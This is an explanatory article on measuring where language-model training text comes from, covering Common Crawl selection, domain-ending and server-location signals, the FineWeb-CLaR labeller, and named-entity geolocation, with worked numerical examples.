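# Measuring the Geographic and Cultural Origins of Language Model Training Text, and Testing Whose Values Models Represent

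## What the origin of a text means and which texts are measured

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of it, mostly from the web. Developers rarely record which countries the writers were in, which readers they wrote for, or which places they wrote about. Researchers who want to know how much of the text comes from Kenya or Peru therefore have to estimate it from web addresses, names in the text, and mentions of dishes, festivals and customs. Other researchers ask the trained model questions about family, religion or authority and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. It is harder to determine how far the mix of training text explains the model's answers.

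### The texts

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a large body of text made up mostly of web pages. Post-training then uses far smaller sets of instructions, preferences and reasoning examples to shape how the model behaves.

Most of the pretraining corpora that outsiders can inspect draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Common Crawl puts the archive at more than 10 petabytes, and its November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Its staff say the archive is not the entire web, though people often describe it that way. Baack (2024) interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and the engineer called the archive's share of all existing addresses "very, very small".

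The way Common Crawl selects pages affects the geographic mix of its text. Since 2017 it has relied mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how close a web domain is to all others through links. The score of a domain x is the sum, over every other domain y, of 1/d(y, x), where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. Counting only the first two steps, a domain with direct links from 100 others and two-step links from 1,000 more scores 100 + 500 = 600, while a local newspaper with 3 direct links and 40 two-step links scores 3 + 20 = 23. Common Crawl gives each page its domain's score, raises the score of pages it has not visited recently, and fills a monthly quota with the highest-scoring pages. It is therefore more likely to include a high-scoring domain, and it collects more pages from that domain.

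This rule disadvantages sites that few others link to, and Baack argues that the loss falls on communities with little presence online. The crawl also favors English because the crawler runs from the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Some large sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler altogether. Crawls also repeat many addresses. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion, about a third, had addresses new to the archive. Common Crawl has tried to widen its coverage by asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites. About a year in, the project had added only some 4,700 addresses from 67 people, though the effect may be larger than that number suggests because the crawler can find more pages from each address.

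Developers filter the raw archive before training on it, because it is full of menus, error messages, duplicates and abuse. They usually filter by language, by keyword and by a classifier's quality score, and they remove repeated text. In 2019, Google filtered a single Common Crawl snapshot to make C4, an early and widely used English dataset. CulturaX is a multilingual dataset made by filtering. FineWeb covers English and FineWeb-2 covers other languages; *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) counts 30.9 billion documents in the two together. Post-training datasets are far smaller, as *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) shows by listing the sizes of several popular ones.

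| Dataset | Use | Size | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | Pretraining | 30.9 billion documents | Filtered Common Crawl, sorted by detected language |
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 7.18 billion documents | Filtered multilingual web crawls |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions | 2.15 million examples | Old and new examples, partly machine-generated |
| Aya Dataset | Instructions | 204,000 examples | Contributions from a multilingual community |
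| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 114,000 examples | Selected from existing sets, many of them machine-generated |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences | 63,900 examples | User prompts with ratings by an AI |
| PRISM | Preferences | 8,010 examples | Contributions from a multilingual community |

Audits use the datasets in the table because all of them are open. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the most opaque areas.

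The EU's AI Act has improved this a little by obliging providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began in August 2026. But under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers are asked for national or regional characteristics of the overall data only where that information is "readily available". They are asked to describe the geography of crawled pages in narrative form, and they don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 such summaries and listed 46 models that lacked one. The evaluated summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got C or C+ for transparency, and C or D+ for usefulness. Open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative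 got the top grades.

Extending a measurement of FineWeb to a closed model means assuming that the closed corpus has a similar make-up. That assumption has some support, since at least 64% of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered Common Crawl, according to Mozilla Foundation research cited by Common Crawl. However, Baack notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and nobody outside those companies can check how the crawlers select pages.

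### Five senses of origin

An Arabic recipe for koshari, the Egyptian dish of rice, lentils, pasta and fried onions, might have a .com address and a French host. Al Ghussin and colleagues use an Egyptian recipe hosted this way to explain why a web address has no single correct country label. If the cook also grew up in Alexandria, now lives in Berlin, and mentions in passing that the pasta came to Egypt from Italy, the question "where is this text from?" has at least five answers.

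| Sense of origin | Answer for the recipe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the author is | Germany | Seldom any on the page itself |
| Where the server is | France | The server's numerical internet address |
| Which audience the text addresses | Egypt | A tag in the page's code that pairs Arabic with Egypt |
| Which places the text mentions | Egypt, Italy | Place names in the text |
| Whose culture the text describes | Egyptian | The dish, the ingredients, the customs around the meal |

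When people ask where a text comes from, most mean where its author is, which is the hardest kind of origin to determine. Auditors usually use publisher location instead, the country where the person or organisation behind the text is based, but often they can't determine that either. The ending of a web address is a hint when it belongs to a country, as .ke belongs to Kenya, but in Common Crawl's figures for early 2026, 44.95% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no particular country. Author location hardly makes sense for machine-generated training examples, since no person wrote them.

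The places a text mentions are easier to identify, because the evidence is in the text. Named-entity recognition software marks the names of people, places and organisations. Entity linking then matches each name to one entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata, so that "Alexandria" is identified as the port in Egypt rather than the city in Virginia.

None of the five answers is wrong, but two audits can seem to disagree when they use similar words for different ones. The region labels in FineWeb-CLaR link a web address to a country, while the geolocation tags of Sahu and colleagues record the place the content is about. A London newspaper's report on an election in Nairobi could count as British by the first method and Kenyan by the second. The two audits could therefore report different shares for Kenya, such as 2% and 0.5%, and both be right.

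Which origin to measure depends on the purpose. Finding out whose voices a model learned from requires knowing where the author is from or, failing that, the publisher. Finding out whether the model has had a chance to learn about Egypt requires only the places and culture a text describes, even if its author lives in Berlin. The server's location is a poor guide to either, because it mostly reflects who sells hosting.

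### Language, country and culture

Language is not a good enough stand-in for origin when a text is in one of the large languages, even though corpora such as FineWeb-2 already label the language of every document. A page in Spanish may come from Madrid, Lima, Mexico City or Los Angeles. Arabic is an official language from Morocco to Oman, so the label "Arabic" on the koshari recipe narrows its origin only to some twenty countries. An English label narrows the origin even less, because people all over the world publish in English whether or not they speak it at home. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, give an example of what a language label hides. "Kopi Ga Dai" in Singaporean English and "double-double" in Canada both mean coffee with extra sweetness and creaminess, but the two drinks are very different.

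Even a correct country label does not identify a text's culture. Tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, as Liu and colleagues point out, so there is no single Chinese way to eat it. The Basque Country lies on both sides of the border between Spain and France, so country labels divide its texts between the two states, although the region has its own language and top-level domain, .eus. Migration also brings several cultures under one country label. For example, a count by publisher's country assigns the Berlin cook's Egyptian recipe to Germany.

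Tests of models have the same weakness. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined some twenty benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found six that treat countries as if they were cultures. One puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers elsewhere. The criticism rests on an older argument from anthropology that national borders result from conquest, colonial rule and politics, and that ways of life extend across them.

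Auditors still use countries, which is reasonable because population figures and the samples of the World Values Survey, the usual human baseline for models, are both organized by country. A corpus count in any other unit has little to be compared with. AlKhamissi and colleagues want to keep the nation as one layer among several. In practice, that means reporting countries and adding language, region or religion wherever the data allow.

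### Two working definitions of culture

An audit that counts cultural content needs some rule for what counts. Two are in use, and they do different jobs.

The definition of Liu and colleagues covers the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and keep changing through contact with one another. Their taxonomy divides it into three branches:

- Ideational elements are concepts (such as a dish or a holiday), knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems.
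- Linguistic elements are dialects, and styles, registers and genres.
- Social elements are relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics.

The koshari recipe includes elements from all three. The dish is a concept, and the trick for crisp onions is knowledge. Egyptian turns of phrase are dialect. A remark about what to serve when in-laws visit involves a relationship and a setting. The scheme is well suited to labelling text, and Al Ghussin and colleagues use it for that purpose. They split values into four categories, which increases the number of elements from eleven to fourteen.

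AlKhamissi and colleagues sort tests into four categories by which aspect of culture they measure. Culture as knowledge means the facts and traditions a model can recall, such as what goes into koshari. Culture as preference means shared moral, social or political attitudes, of the kind surveys measure. Culture as dynamics means what people do in a situation, such as how many times a guest in Cairo should refuse a second helping before accepting. Culture as bias means stereotypes, such as what a model assumes about a person because their name sounds Egyptian. Most of the benchmarks they examined focus on knowledge and preference, which are the easiest to score. Sahu and colleagues have since applied the four categories to training data, adding one for general cultural content and one for text with no cultural content.

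The word "knowledge" can mislead because schemes define it differently. Liu and colleagues use it for one narrow element, separate from concepts such as dishes and holidays, while AlKhamissi and colleagues use it for all of these. A figure for "cultural knowledge" therefore means little unless the audit says which scheme it uses.

### Knowing a culture and representing its values

A model can describe Egyptian customs accurately and still answer questions about marriage or religion as hardly any Egyptian would. Knowledge and values need separate tests because they have different standards of success. *DiSCo* (2026), a framework for measuring the cultural preferences of models, points out that knowledge tests assume a correct answer, while opinion tests assume a target distribution. Koshari contains lentils, so a model that leaves them out has made a mistake. But if 70 of 100 Egyptians agree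 with a statement about parental authority and 30 disagree, a model that answers as an Egyptian respondent and agrees every time matches the majority view but overstates agreement by 30 percentage points.

Neither standard covers requests that have many acceptable answers, such as planning a wedding meal when the user names no country. The kind of meal a model tends to suggest is its default, and *DiSCo* treats this default as a separate thing to measure. A model could do well on questions about Egyptian facts and come close to Egyptian survey answers when told to, but still suggest an American wedding meal when no country is named.

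### The order of work

A complete study goes through six steps, and mistakes in the early ones carry through to the end.

1. Choose the sense of origin that fits the question, and keep to it.
2. Label the texts with a country, a place or a cultural category, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
3. Count, and report the texts that got no label. If 40 of 1,000 Arabic pages carry an Egyptian label and 750 carry none, Egypt has 4% of the sample but 16% of the labelled pages.
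4. Compare the counts with a baseline, such as each country's share of the world's Arabic speakers. Without one, 16% is neither high nor low.
5. Test the model, with separate tests for knowledge and for values.
6. Connect the corpus to the behaviour. A model that learned from little Egyptian text and also matches Egyptian survey answers badly fits the idea that the first caused the second, but post-training could produce the same pattern, and so could a badly worded question.

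## Finding where a web page was published

Few pages state where their publisher is, so auditors infer it from the ending of the web address, other words in the address, the locale declared in the page's code, and the server's location. All four are easy to collect for millions of pages, but each is prone to different errors. Researchers have also located sites from what their owners write on an "about" page, as in the AboutMe dataset.

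### The ending of the address

A page's country-code domain, such as .fr, is the easiest signal to collect because an auditor can read it from the address without opening the page. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, has a copy of Common Crawl's address index with a row for each of 2.19 billion pages, and a short query can count them by domain ending. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides domain counts for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the addresses in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX, so others can compare the raw crawl with what remained after filtering.

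In March 2025, 42.37% of the addresses in Common Crawl's monthly crawl had a country-code ending, but some countries use their endings much more than others. American publishers mostly choose .com, so *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) warns that .us doesn't represent American pages the way .nz represents New Zealand's. The March 2025 crawl has 6.5 million pages under .nz and only 5.0 million under .us, although the United States has more than sixty times as many people. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) gives Estonia as an example of a country that counting by ending overstates. The same crawl has 4.0 million pages under .ee, which would make Estonia's web four-fifths as large as America's.

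Registrars also sell some country codes worldwide as brands. The ending .io belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, .ai to Anguilla, .tv to Tuvalu, .me to Montenegro and .co to Colombia. Together these five account for only about 1.2% of the pages in the March 2025 crawl, so they hardly affect a global total. But they badly distort the figures for the places themselves. For example, .tv has more pages than .us, although Tuvalu has only around 10,000 people.

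Audits usually handle this by ignoring a list of domain endings, but ignoring .co removes genuine Colombian pages along with those of start-ups. The lists differ between audits and need updating as the popularity of endings changes. The Internet Society's *Measuring ccTLD Growth* reports that use of .tk, which belongs to the Pacific territory of Tokelau, has fallen by 97%.

Even if domain endings identified countries perfectly, they would locate only the pages that a crawl contains. *This Is a Local Domain* (2023) compared six years of public data, from Common Crawl and from logs of website security certificates, with the complete lists of domains under 19 country endings. The public data contained between 43% and 80% of the domains, depending on the country. If two countries had a million domains each, and the data contained 80% of one country's domains and 43% of the other's, the first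 would seem to have almost twice as many.

The mix of pages in Common Crawl also changes from year to year. Country endings accounted for 30% of its pages in 2012, about 8% in 2014 and about 45% in 2026. The web can't have lost two thirds of its local pages in a year or two, so much of this movement must come from how Common Crawl chose pages. A faulty setting caused one dip. According to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, it kept .co.uk, .com.br, .com.au and 20 other two-part endings out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. The share of pages under .uk was 2.38% in 2021, 0.77% in 2023 and 2.09% in 2024. A corpus built from the 2023 crawls alone would be short of British, Brazilian and Australian text because of this error.

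### Corpora sorted by country

Linguists sorted web text by country before anyone used the method to audit language models. In 2015 Mark Davies and Robert Fuchs described GloWbE, a corpus of 1.9 billion words of English web text divided by country. Davies's later NOW corpus lists a source address and a country for each news article. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used NOW to train models from scratch. After filtering, their data included about 10 million articles from America and 4 million from Africa.

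The largest attempt to cover all languages is the Corpus of Global Language Use, described in *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020). Dunn built it from 147 billion Common Crawl pages collected between 2014 and 2019, keeping only pages whose domain had a country-code ending. Dunn excluded .com and six endings that registrars sell worldwide, and removed repeated text. This left 423 billion words from 158 countries, each with at least a million words.

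Dunn then compared the result with population figures. Western Europe has 5.7% of the world's people but 33.65% of the words in the corpus, up from 14.55% in the previous version. The share rose mainly because Dunn raised the limit on pages per country, which keeps the corpus manageable. Both percentages depend on that limit, so neither measures Western Europe's share of the text on the web.

Across countries, the number of words in the web corpus correlates with population at 0.431. The correlation rises to 0.573 when Dunn multiplies population by the share of people online and weights the product by income per person. That still explains only about a third of the variation (0.573 squared is 0.33). Some of the rest presumably comes from using address endings to locate sites. Dunn also collected tweets from within 50 kilometers of 10,000 cities, a method that doesn't rely on address endings.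 Sub-Saharan Africa supplied 7.10% of the words in the tweets, against 1.39% in the web corpus. People there may tweet more than they publish on websites, but discarding every African site on .com would also produce a gap like this.

### Words in the address and the declared locale

Large companies often run one site for many countries and put the country in the address, as in uk.example.com or example.com/jp/. These tokens help locate some .com pages, but short ones are ambiguous. The token "it" might mean Italy or be an English word, "me" might mean Montenegro or a user's profile, and "de" often marks the German language, so it can also appear on pages for Austrian readers. Common Crawl tried a similar method on Arabic domains. It split names into words, such as "saudi", "lawyers" and "net" for saudi-lawyers.net, and searched them for countries and capitals. Together with domain endings,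 this identified a country for 25% of the domains. Nine of the ten most common countries were Arab, and the other was Montenegro, evidently because of its .me ending.

A page's code can also specify its locale. The language tag "ar-EG", for example, marks Arabic for Egypt. It can appear in the page's language attribute or in og:locale, a metadata field that social networks read when someone shares a link. Servers can send a similar language header with the page. These declarations come closest to stating an intended audience, but nobody verifies them, many give a language without a country, and server software often fills them in by default. A Kenyan blogger who never changes the settings of an American template may publish under "en-US".

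### Server location

Commercial databases can match a server's numerical internet address to a country for almost any site that is still online, including .com sites, and early audits of training text relied on them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, looked up 175,000 random web addresses from C4 and found 51.3% of the pages, about 90,000, on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many (about 3,000 pages), the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (fewer than 35 pages), although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

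*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) repeated the exercise with 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora. Again, most pages were on American servers, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries.

Both studies caution that publishers don't always host their sites locally. Large sites also keep copies in several countries and serve each reader a nearby one, so the country an auditor finds can depend on where the auditor is. IPinfo's *A look at 20 country-code TLDs, 80 million domains* (2026) found that most .in sites are hosted outside India and most .fr sites outside France. IPinfo, which sells this kind of data, assigned each site to the country where its hosting network is registered, so a site in an American cloud company's Mumbai data center would count as American.

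The figure for Nigeria therefore reflects both a shortage of Nigerian pages and a habit of hosting abroad, and server data can't separate the two. Address endings suggest that the shortage is real. In the March 2025 crawl, .ng had 1.6 million pages, about a quarter as many as .nz, although Nigeria has more than 200 million people. But Nigerians also publish on .com, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

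### The FineWeb-CLaR labeller

Al Ghussin and colleagues combined several of these signals to label all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They warn against treating a region label as the location of an author or an audience. The region labeller doesn't use a document's text, and their separate topic labels can't influence the region labels.

They first built a lookup table from a sample of Common Crawl records dating from 2008 to 2026. For each record they took the address at three levels of detail: the registered domain (example.com), the full host name (food.example.com), and the host name with the first part of the path (food.example.com/eg). They call these signatures. Each record adds a vote for a country to its signatures, and the vote weighs more when several signals agree:

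- An ending that matches both the page's language tag and the server's language header counts 3.0.
- An ending with no header to compare counts 2.0.
- A token such as /jp/ counts 2.0 with support from a header and 1.5 without.
- An ending that a country-specific header contradicts counts 1.0.

A header alone usually counts for nothing, because so many are defaults.

The votes then determine each signature's confidence tier. A signature is in the high tier if the winning country has at least 20 weighted votes, has at least 90% of all votes, and appears in three or more crawls. The medium tier requires 7 votes, 75% and two crawls, and the low tier requires 3 votes and 70%. Al Ghussin and colleagues chose these cut-offs by looking through samples of candidate rows. The finished table excludes signatures below the low tier and has 1,335,000 rows.

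To label a document, the program goes through the evidence in a fixed order and stops at the first match.

| Order | Evidence | Example | Share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country or locale setting after the question mark | ?country=ca | 0.05% |
| 2 | Table row for host and first part of path | food.example.com/eg | 0.72% |
| 3 | Table row for host | food.example.com | 11.19% |
| 4 | Table row for registered domain | example.com | 3.06% |
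| 5 | Country token in the address | uk.example.com | 1.11% |
| 6 | Country-code ending, unless sold worldwide | .de | 9.49% |
| 7 | No evidence | example.com | 74.39% |

In total, 25.61% of the documents get a country and 74.39% get none. Only 14.97% have a label that comes from the lookup table.

### One address, step by step

Suppose the koshari recipe is at food.example.com/eg/koshari, on a site with sections for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. The sample of crawl records has 13 pages from the Egyptian section, collected over four crawls. On ten of the pages, a header supports the /eg/ token, which gives 10 × 2.0 = 20 votes. The other three have only the token, which gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 votes. Egypt has 24.5 votes and no other country has any, so food.example.com/eg enters the table in the high tier. If the same votes came from a single crawl, it would be in the low tier.

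The host name does worse. If Saudi Arabia has 30 votes from its own section and Morocco has 15, the total for food.example.com is 69.5, and Saudi Arabia leads with 43% of it. That is under 70%, so neither the host nor the domain gets a row.

The recipe's address has no country setting after a question mark, so the labeller checks the host and path, finds the row, and records Egypt with high confidence. If the site later moves the recipe to food.example.com/koshari, every step fails and the recipe gets no label, even though the page, its language, and its "ar-EG" tag are unchanged. If someone links to the original address with ?country=sa at the end, the label becomes Saudi Arabia, because the labeller checks the country setting first.

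### Checks against server and declared locale

No verified set of correct labels exists to test these labels against, so Al Ghussin and colleagues drew 1,000 addresses from each tier, plus 1,000 whose label came only from steps 5 and 6, and compared each label with the server's country and the locale that the page declares. The percentages below cover only the addresses that had the signals being compared.

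| Label | Same as server | Same as declared locale | All three agree | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 21.9% | 41.4% | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Medium tier | 19.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Low tier | 17.1% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 22.6% |
| No table row | 37.8% | 17.1% | 9.3% | 33.2% |

Al Ghussin and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the tiers work, since three-way disagreement grows as confidence falls. This seems to support the ranking of the tiers, but neighboring tiers differ by only a few points, and samples of this size have a margin of error of at least two points.

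The absolute levels of agreement are less reassuring, because even in the high tier most labels differ from the page's declared locale where there is one. This comparison should also favor the labeller, since the pages' language tags had already contributed votes to the lookup table. Low agreement with the server's location is weaker evidence of error, because many sites are hosted abroad. Labels with no row in the lookup table match the server's location most often, probably because many of them are based on a country-code domain ending, and local businesses that buy a local domain tend to buy local hosting with it. However, these labels also have the highest rate of cases where the label, declared locale and server location all differ.

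These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. The recipe from Egypt on a French server would count as a mismatch in the second column even though its label is correct. A page could also match on all three counts while its author is writing from somewhere else.

### Pages without a label

Computing country shares from only the labeled pages would skew the results, because the 74.39% without a label are far from a random selection. A page usually lacks a label when it is on .com or .org with no country in the address, and publishers in some countries use such addresses much more than others.

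Language makes the largest difference to whether a document gets a country label. Al Ghussin and colleagues also ran the labeller on an earlier collection that had all of FineWeb-2 but only a small sample of English, and it assigned a country to 57.20% of the documents. The rate was 54.63% with a somewhat larger English sample and 25.61% with all of the English text. Adding the rest of the English text brought in 25.4 billion documents, of which 4.9 billion, or about 19%, got a label.

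English pages published by Americans are probably the most likely to go unlabelled, since Americans rarely use .us. British English is the largest locale in the labelled data, with 1.33 billion documents, which suggests that the labels don't reflect who publishes in English.

A made-up example shows how far this can shift the shares. Of a million English pages, 700,000 are American, 200,000 are British and 100,000 are Indian. The labeller finds a country for 5% of the American pages, 60% of the British pages and 40% of the Indian pages.

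| Country | True share | Labelled pages | Share of labelled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 35,000 | 17.9% |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 120,000 | 61.5% |
| India | 10% | 40,000 | 20.5% |

Overall, 19.5% of pages are labelled, close to the real rate, and every label is correct. Yet the United States falls from first place to last. The labels alone show only that the American share of all pages is between 3.5% (if no unlabelled page is American) and 84% (if all of them are).

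Checking a small sample by hand narrows that range. Suppose the auditor draws 400 of the 805,000 unlabelled pages at random, looks up each publisher, and finds that 330 are American, or 82.5%. This suggests that about 664,000 of the unlabelled pages have American publishers. Adding the 35,000 pages already labelled American gives 69.9% of the million, with a margin of about 3 points either way. In practice, the auditor would be unable to identify some publishers, which would widen the margin.

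Pages labelled as coming from small countries may be unrepresentative or mislabelled. In 34% of the locales that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined more closely, one domain supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 locales, a single domain, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm, supplied all of them. Middle Africa, where most countries use French or Portuguese, has 20.5 million English documents and only 1.6 million in its countries' other main languages. Much of this English text seems more likely to come from brand endings that the exclusion list missed than from Cameroon's many English speakers, but Al Ghussin and colleagues don't test that explanation.

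### Coverage across corpora

The share of text with a country label varies widely between collections, and often for reasons unrelated to geography.

| Collection | Evidence for the label | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus of Global Language Use | Country-code ending | 100% of pages |
| FineWeb-2 with a small English sample | FineWeb-CLaR labeller | 57.20% of documents |
| Common Crawl, March 2025 | Country-code ending, including .io and .ai | 42.37% of pages |
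| FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | FineWeb-CLaR labeller | 25.61% of documents |
| Common Crawl's Arabic domains | Ending or country name in the domain | 25% of domains |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-2 | Lookup table only | 14.97% of documents |

Dunn's corpus has full coverage because Dunn kept only pages with an identifiable place of publication, so the coverage figure leaves out the discarded pages. FineWeb and FineWeb-2 together have lower coverage than raw Common Crawl, even with a more elaborate method, because at least four fifths of their documents are in English. Comparing Kenya's share across two of these rows would mix differences in the text with differences in what the methods can detect.

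### Choosing between coverage and precision

An auditor who uses the FineWeb-CLaR labels must decide how weak a label to accept. The high tier covers 2.4 billion documents, or 7.71% of the total. All labels together cover 7.9 billion documents, but more than 40% of those have no support from the lookup table.

Someone who wants a collection of Egyptian pages to read or train on should use the high tier, since wrong pages do more harm than missing ones. Someone who wants to claim that a corpus has hardly any text from Malawi should also count pages with weaker labels, since some of the missing text may be there. Comparing countries is harder. Strict tiers keep the bias toward countries whose sites use the national domain ending. They also favor large and long-lived sites, because a site needs many votes over several crawls to qualify. The safest course is to compute each country's share with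 and without the weaker labels, and correct both results using a hand-checked sample of unlabelled pages. If a country's rank differs between the two, the data can't support a claim about its rank.

Whatever method auditors choose, they should report which evidence and tiers they counted, which domain endings they excluded, which crawls the text came from, and how many pages in each language got no label, so that readers can repeat the work. They should also give shares of both labelled documents and all documents, since the 1.33 billion British English documents are 16.8% of the labelled documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 but 4.3% of all documents.

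## Finding the places a text talks about with named-entity recognition

A web address gives a country for only about a quarter of the documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The text itself provides more evidence, because many documents name people, places or organisations whose countries an auditor can look up. Counting these countries shows which places the documents mention rather than where their publishers are based.

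Some pages even give an exact location. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 39,900 random documents from each of three crawls, from 2019, 2021 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find street addresses and map coordinates, and reviewed its answers by hand. They estimate that 18.7% of documents contain an address or coordinates, with little difference between English and other languages. The margin of error of 0.5 percentage points either way covers only sampling error, not any addresses that Gemini missed.

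The share of pages that name any place must be higher, because Ilyankou and colleagues left out landmarks and places mentioned in passing. Their figure also mixes two senses of origin, since it counts both addresses that indicate where the publisher is, such as one at the foot of a shop's website, and addresses that indicate what the text is about, such as one in a restaurant review.

### From names to countries

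In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) map text to countries in three steps. They find the named entities in a text, link each one to its Wikidata entry, and read the country from that entry. The last step uses different Wikidata properties for different kinds of entity.

| Kind of entity | Wikidata properties |
|---|---|
| Person | Place of birth (P19), place of death (P20), country of citizenship (P27) |
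| Place | Country (P17) |
| Organisation | Location (P276), headquarters (P159) |

Birthplaces and headquarters are often towns, so the program needs a second lookup to find the country that each town is in.

The entry for Nicolaus Copernicus lists Toruń as his birthplace and Frombork as his place of death, both in Poland. It lists his citizenship as the Kingdom of Poland, which has its own entry and matches no modern country. The program ignores such states, so Copernicus counts for Poland only because of the two towns. Albert Einstein counts for both Germany and the United States because he was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. He was also a Swiss citizen for most of his life, so a complete citizenship record would add Switzerland.

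Copernicus is still assigned a country when former states are ignored, but a minor official whose entry lists only Yugoslav citizenship and no birthplace is not. Croatia and Ukraine probably lose more mentions under this rule than Spain does.

Auditors also have to choose how to count entities linked to several countries. Suppose a text names only Einstein, who is linked to Germany and the United States, and Copernicus, who is linked to Poland. If each country gets a full point, each has a third of the total. If Einstein's point is split between his two countries, Poland has half. Either rule is defensible, but audits that use different rules aren't comparable.

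The same method works on text that a model has written. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, had small models of the time generate more than 100,000 sentences per experiment and mapped the names in them. The sentences mentioned 246 countries and territories, but about 11.5% of the entities came from the United States. The linker could account for some of that share if it tends to choose American entries when a name is ambiguous.

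### Whether names show where text belongs

Faisal and colleagues assume that people are more likely to write about nearby people, places and events than about distant ones, and that names are enough to detect this.

For both, they cite earlier research on software that guesses a writer's native language. Such software tends to learn topics instead of grammar, and "Merkel" was among the words that most strongly marked writers as German speakers. Their own maps are more mixed. In MasakhaNER, a collection of news in ten African languages that speakers of those languages helped to build, more than 80% of the entities in the Dholuo news were Kenyan, and most of those in the Wolof news came from Senegal, its neighbors and France. But in WikiANN, which consists of Wikipedia text, usually only 10% to 20% of entities came from the countries where most native speakers live. The Swahili news in MasakhaNER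 was no more local than that.

They also tested how well a country's distance from a language's home predicts how often texts in that language mention it. Distance alone explained between 3% and 8% of the variation in four question-and-answer datasets and 10% in MasakhaNER, far less than the size of a country's economy did. This is a weak test of the first assumption. If Yoruba writers mention Nigeria constantly and treat all other countries alike, their writing is very local, but distance would still explain little of the variation because Nigeria is only one of some two hundred data points.

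Image captions show the same pattern as the maps. According to *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Japanese captions mention Japan more than any other country, while English captions overrepresent the United States, Britain and Canada and underrepresent African and South American countries. So the first assumption seems to hold for local news and for languages with one main country, but it is much less safe for encyclopedias and for languages used worldwide.

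The second assumption fails for texts whose local content isn't in the names they mention. If the koshari recipe mentions Alexandria and says that the pasta came from Italy, Egypt and Italy are counted once each. The dish itself isn't counted, because it is not a person, a place or an organisation. Without Alexandria, the recipe would seem to come from Italy, or from nowhere if it didn't mention Italy either. Faisal and colleagues also note that a Basque dataset full of names from Madrid and Paris would pass as local, even if it never mentioned the Basque Country.

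When a text has no usable names, its language can indicate a country only if one country dominates the text in that language. In *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the countries that language datasets represent, China accounts for 89.2% of the Chinese-language records that state a country. The survey never assigns a country from language alone when the language is English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili.

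### Linking whole sentences

Most languages have no good named-entity recognition software. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes labelling data by hand for 21 African languages, because without it nobody could train or test a recogniser. Faisal and colleagues therefore tried skipping the recognition step.

The linker, mGENRE, is a neural network that takes a sentence and generates the title of the matching entry piece by piece, in any of more than 100 languages. It normally needs a marker before and after the name, for example around "Einstein" in the Italian sentence "Einstein era un fisico tedesco" (Einstein was a German physicist). The shortcut puts the markers around the whole sentence and keeps all the entries mGENRE returns, usually one to three. This saves a step and can recover names that a recogniser would have missed.

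To test it, they ran mGENRE on the same sentences with and without the names marked. They used datasets that already had marked names, so the comparison is with the best case for name recognition. The table shows the share of cases in which mGENRE ranked the same entry first both times.

| Language | Source of the text | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | WikiANN | 96% |
| Hindi | WikiANN | 85% |
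| Estonian | WikiANN | 83% |
| Quechua | WikiANN | 82% |
| Javanese | WikiANN | 78% |
| Russian | WikiANN | 77% |
| Turkish | WikiANN | 71% |
| Chinese | WikiANN | 47% |
| Kinyarwanda | MasakhaNER | 38% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | MasakhaNER | 36% |
| Japanese | WikiANN | 34% |
| Yoruba | MasakhaNER | 32% |
| Igbo, Wolof | MasakhaNER | 31% |
| Swahili | MasakhaNER | 30% |
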